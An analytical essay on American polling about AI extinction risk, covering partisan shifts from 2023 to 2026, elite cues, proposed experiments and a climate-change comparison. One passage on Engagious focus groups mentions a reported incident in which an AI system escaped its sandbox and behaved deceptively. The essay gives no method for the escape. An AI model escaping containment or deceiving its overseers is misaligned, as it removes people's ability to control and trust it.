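No study seems to have isolated a motive for believing or doubting that AI will cause human extinction. Searches found none that randomly assigned people a stake in AI, or that measured wishful thinking, dread or identity before showing people evidence about the risk. The closest is *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a study of how people judge messages that a chatbot might have helped to write. Participants thought that people they knew well used chatbots much less than Americans in general did. The study treats this as suggestive evidence that people want to think well of their friends. But participants may simply have known their friends' habits, and the question had nothing to do with danger.

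Researchers could test for motivated reasoning directly by giving some participants $200 that grows when the shares of AI companies rise, and others $200 that grows when those shares fall. Both groups would have a reason to pay attention to AI but would hope for opposite news. Everyone would read the same case for worry and the same rebuttal. Half of each group would learn about their money before reading and half afterward, as in Little and Nunnari's experiments.

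With invented results, the average P(doom) might look like this:

| | Learned of the money before reading | Learned of it after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gains if AI shares rise | 14% | 17% |
| Gains if AI shares fall | 21% | 18% |

The gap is one point among people who learned about the money after reading, which could reflect a wish to give an answer that suits their investment. It is seven points among those who knew before reading, so the other six points come from knowing, while they read, that they had something to gain.

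Status and purpose are harder to assign at random. An AI safety fellowship with too many good applicants could choose among them by lottery and ask all of them for their P(doom) a year later. The winners would gain colleagues, an income and a sense of mission, but they would also learn more about the arguments. Giving the losers the same reading list would reduce this difference in knowledge, but the winners would still learn from talking to each other.

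Researchers would need a separate experiment to test the effect of dread, because an article that makes AI more frightening usually also changes the information readers get. They could frighten a random half of the participants with something unrelated, such as a film about a shipwreck, before everyone reads the same two arguments about AI.

A $200 stake is a poor substitute for a fortune or a life's work, so even if the money had no effect, Andreessen and Bengio could each still say that a larger stake had misled the other side.

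## How party and ideology came to divide concern about AI extinction

Liberals have become more likely than conservatives to worry about AI extinction. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told the polling company YouGov that they were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

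This looks like the polarization that the hardening view predicts. But in those three years Americans heard other things besides the arguments, including what their political leaders thought about AI.

### The polls between 2023 and 2026

Since April 2023, YouGov has asked people in nearly the same words how concerned they are, if at all, that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

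| Date | Everyone | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | – | – |
| 2023 (ideology) | – | Liberals 42% | Conservatives 45% |
| November 2023 | 43% | – | – |
| Late 2024 | 36% | – | – |
| March 2025 | 37% | Democrats 38% | Republicans 35% |
| June 2025 | 43% | – | – |
| Spring 2026 | 45% | Democrats 52% | Republicans 48% |
| September 2026 | – | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% |

National concern about AI extinction fell from 43% in November 2023, in a YouGov (2023) survey of 1,989 adults, to 36% a year later, in a YouGov poll that MarketingProfs reported. By the end of June 2025, it was back at 43% (YouGov, 2025).

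Concern recovered in both parties. Between YouGov's polls in March 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and a year later (YouGov, 2026), it rose by 14 points among Democrats and 13 among Republicans, while independents stayed at 38%. The four-point gap between the parties in spring 2026 is well within the margin of error, which is roughly ten points because YouGov interviewed only about 360 Democrats and 310 Republicans.

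Other polls from before 2026 also found little division. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) found that in August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In June 2025, Pew Research Center found that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The October 2025 survey by Travis M. found no significant effect of politics on overall concern, but it was small enough to have missed a modest one. It did find that conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

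An early sign of a split by party came in 2026. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 46% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans. The gap was only four points when YouGov named AI that spring.

The divide may have opened between April and September 2026, or liberals may already have been much more concerned than conservatives in the spring. Many Democrats call themselves moderates, so the gap between liberals and conservatives is often wider than the gap between the parties. To find out when the divide opened, someone would have to break down the earlier polls by ideology.

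### One side moved and the other did not

Concern about extinction is now associated with ideology, which it was not in 2023. This partisan sorting happened because liberals became more worried. Conservatives' level of concern changed by only one point, whereas the backfire theory predicts that three years of warnings would have lowered it.

Conservatives ended about as worried as they began, but their level of concern probably changed in between. If they roughly followed Republicans, they became less worried before 2025, more worried over the following year, and perhaps slightly less worried after that. The share of Republicans who were "not at all concerned" fell from 29% in March 2025 to 17% in spring 2026, though some of them may have moved only as far as "not sure", which rose from 10% to 17%.

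Conservatives' average concern could stay the same even if the warnings partly backfired. Frightening news might raise their concern while irritation with the people delivering the warnings lowered it by about as much. Polls can't separate these effects because they have no control group.

Pollsters also interview different people each time, and people can change what they call themselves. If worried moderates had started to call themselves liberals, the liberal figure would have risen without anyone becoming more worried. But many liberals must also have changed their minds, because new labels alone could have lifted the figure from 42% to 61% only if about 49 newcomers, all of them worried, had joined for every 100 liberals in 2023.

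The polls don't show why. An argument about AI goals, losing work to a chatbot, an alarming news story and dislike of technology billionaires could each produce the same answer to YouGov's question.

### A party gap over AI's other dangers

A poll taken on September 18–21, 2026, seems to show an even wider divide. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats said the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

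This 24-point gap between the parties may be older than it looks, because the question covers every kind of risk. In March 2025, when Democrats and Republicans hardly differed over extinction, they already differed over most of AI's nearer dangers:

| Possible result of AI | Democrats "very concerned" | Republicans "very concerned" |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of political propaganda | 70% | 43% |
| Misleading deepfakes | 69% | 55% |
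| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 40% |
| More powerful surveillance states | 54% | 39% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 55% | 49% |
| End of the human race | 12% | 14% |

The 27-point gap over propaganda was slightly larger than the gap over "very serious" risks 18 months later, in September 2026. Democrats answering the later question could have been thinking of elections, deepfakes and surveillance. Extinction was the exception to this partisan divide in 2025, but that may be changing.

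This suggests another explanation for the rise among liberals. People who already distrust a technology for one reason may more easily believe a new accusation against it, much as people in the nanotechnology experiments based their worries on older issues. Liberals already had more worries about AI, so the same extinction warning could have raised their concern more. They would then have been responding to the arguments, but in a way that depended on attitudes they already held.

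### Why both sides still want safeguards

Americans agree much more about what to do about AI than about how dangerous it is. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), written for the research center AP-NORC, describes a poll in which eight in ten adults said the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that this concern crosses party lines. Overall, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

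Concern about AI extinction has more room to divide the parties than support for safeguards does, because more Americans are unconcerned than oppose safeguards. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and 25% were not. It also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% would not. YouGov estimates that about a third of adults are Republicans. If all the opponents of the standards were Republicans, they would make up at most about 27% of the party, while the unconcerned would make up about three-quarters if they were all Republicans.

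People also have many reasons to support a safeguard. In the same poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. About 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who finds the idea of extinction absurd can still want outside inspectors because they worry about fraud or job losses, or because they dislike the companies.

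Poll respondents can also support safeguards without paying for them. The political scientist Donald Stokes used the term "valence issues" for questions on which nearly everyone wants the same outcome, such as less corruption. Keeping AI under human control is nearly a valence issue, since hardly anyone campaigns for the opposite. People who estimate the danger very differently can still agree on a cheap precaution, just as neighbors who disagree about the chance of a fire may each buy a smoke alarm. People are more likely to disagree about an expensive precaution.

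Support for safeguards drops when they would halt AI development. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The difference between a P(doom) of 5% and one of 60% would matter most in deciding whether to support a halt.

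The parties also agree less about safeguards than headlines suggest. In March 2025, 83% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI. That 17-point gap is as large as the gap between liberals and conservatives in concern about extinction in September 2026. Regulation looks less divisive because majorities of both parties want more of it, whereas only one ideological side has a majority concerned about extinction.

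Opinions on particular laws can be even less firm. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) surveyed voters three times in 2025 about whether federal law should override state AI laws, and describes the results as overwhelmingly bipartisan. But when YouGov asked in spring 2026 about the federal government blocking state laws, 40% opposed it, 31% favored it and 30% were not sure. A well-known politician could probably persuade many of those who were not sure.

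### How elite cues work

Most people will never study AI safety, but many know which politicians they trust. When a trusted leader takes a position, supporters can adopt it without hearing an argument. A position taken by a leader they dislike can push them the other way. These cues divide the public only if leaders disagree and people notice. Zaller expected the widest gaps among people who follow politics closely, because they know what each side's leaders have said.

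The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen demonstrated the effect in *Party over Policy* (2003). He showed students either a generous welfare program or a strict one. When no party was named, liberals preferred the generous program and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party supported the program, they tended to side with their own party, whether the program was generous or strict. They still believed that the program's content had decided their view.

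In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Americans that Donald Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one on the same issue. Many Republicans moved toward whichever policy they thought he favored. People who called themselves conservative or knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him. An experiment like this exposes even inattentive voters to cues that, in Zaller's account, they usually miss.

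A balanced debate could worsen the division between liberals and conservatives if arguments caused it. If cues of this kind caused it instead, the debate might do little harm as long as the speakers did not sound like representatives of the two parties.

### Testing the cue account against 2026

By October 2026 Trump had opposed slowing AI development because he feared China would gain an advantage, while leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Disagreement like this among prominent people could split the public, and it is consistent with concern having risen among liberals but not among conservatives.

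However, Trump's objection concerns what the United States should do, not whether AI could kill everyone. A person can accept that AI is very dangerous and still want America to build it before China does. If his followers were copying his position, conservatives and liberals should have divided over slowing AI before they divided over extinction. Instead, Ortutay and Sanders describe concern about the speed of development as bipartisan, while belief in the danger has split along ideological lines. People may infer from a leader's support for AI that it can't be very dangerous, but that is a weaker link than the one tested by Cohen and by Barber and Pope.

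The cue account must also explain why liberals were the ones who moved. Democratic leaders had not clearly claimed the issue. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 51% of voters said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. In the October AP-NORC poll, few Americans thought either party had an advantage. Liberals might instead have been reacting against Trump. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI, though many of them may disapprove of almost everything he does.

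The company leaders' warnings in the fall came too late to have started the change, because national concern had been rising since early 2025. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) dates the warnings to shortly before September 16. They might have added to liberals' concern if YouGov conducted its September interviews afterward. But company leaders had given similar warnings since 2023, when several signed the extinction statement, and concern fell during the following year.

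The midterm campaigns in the fall don't fully explain the partisan divide either. Candidates argued a lot about data centers, but the Annenberg survey had found opposition to local data centers growing in both parties. Politicians have less reason to take opposite sides on an issue that annoys both Democrats and Republicans.

Cues from politicians therefore probably explain at most part of the divide, mainly why conservatives stopped becoming more worried. An experiment could test this by telling a random third of participants that Trump opposes slowing AI, another third that prominent Democrats want to slow it, and the last third nothing. Everyone would then give their P(doom) and their views on several safeguards. If hearing the cues changed people's views on safeguards but not their P(doom), the cues could not explain the split over extinction.

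### A warning from executives and a real incident

Message testing from the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how the messenger might matter. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on July 28 and 29 and again on August 13 and 20. Participants gave moment-by-moment reactions to a script, a method known as dial testing, and then discussed the script.

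In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face hack, emphasizing that the AI system had escaped its sandbox and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Engagious reports that the story had a sizable effect on both liberals and conservatives, and that many were horrified.

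The contrast in July resembles the national pattern, in which liberals became more worried and conservatives did not. The contrast is odd, though, because liberals have no obvious loyalty to Musk. They may have found the warnings easier to believe because such admissions seemed to hurt the executives' own businesses. Conservatives may have suspected, as Andreessen does, that the executives wanted regulation for their own benefit. Engagious did not test either explanation.

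If the result is real, it supports Coppock's distinction between group cues and information. Conservatives discounted claims from people they had reason to distrust, then responded to news of an event. Skeptical forecasters in the 2023 exchange also said a demonstration of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory.

But this is weak evidence. Focus groups are small, and Engagious reports impressions instead of percentages. It did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. In August, for example, it added an acknowledgment that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that AI is dehumanizing. Engagious was also looking for a story that would build support for regulation, so it had a reason to interpret the results favorably. The randomized experiments on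 extinction warnings are much better evidence of whether warnings persuade people, though they provide less information about conservatives in particular.

The groups also help explain why safeguards remain popular. In July, participants supported six proposals whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents, and a switch for turning AI off in a crisis. Conservatives were wary of "more regulation" but more willing to accept specific measures. Some conservative men shared Trump's worry about China, fearing that it would ignore any limits the United States set for itself. Most of these men still favored a binding international agreement.

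Engagious also tested an opposing script that promised huge gains in health, food production and the economy, but participants did not believe many of its claims. A skeptic who answered the extinction argument directly might have been more convincing. The sessions therefore show little about what people would think after hearing a good case on each side.

### What happened with climate change

Climate change is a precedent for a scientific warning becoming a party dispute. Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright use Gallup polls to trace the split in *A Widening Gap* (2008). In 1997, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans. Most of the gap came from Democrats becoming more convinced, much as liberals have become more worried about AI.

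In the fall of 1997, the United States had something close to a national debate on global warming. The Clinton administration campaigned for an international climate treaty, opponents replied, and the news covered both. Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser (2000) interviewed Americans before and after for *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate about Global Warming*. Opinion in the country as a whole barely changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart. Because the president led one side, people could have been responding to him, to the evidence, or to both.

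In *Party Cues in the News*, Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) give more weight to who delivers the message. They found that news stories on climate change quoted Democratic politicians more often than Republican ones, and that Republican skepticism tended to grow after Democrats became more prominent. On this account, hearing the science from Democrats was enough to make Republicans doubt it, even without their own leaders telling them to. If the same thing happens with AI, a campaign by Democratic politicians against extinction risk could reduce Republican support for addressing that risk, even if all its arguments were sound.

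The comparison with climate change has limits. Oil companies spent years encouraging doubt about climate change, whereas executives at the leading AI companies are among those warning about extinction. Climate policy also threatened jobs in particular industries and regions from the start, while most voters find it harder to see what would be lost by slowing AI.

Climate opinion also shows how long a divide can take to develop. Republican belief in global warming fell furthest around 2010, more than a decade after the parties began to separate. Conservatives' concern about AI extinction was almost the same in September 2026 as in 2023, but three years is too short to rule out a later decline.
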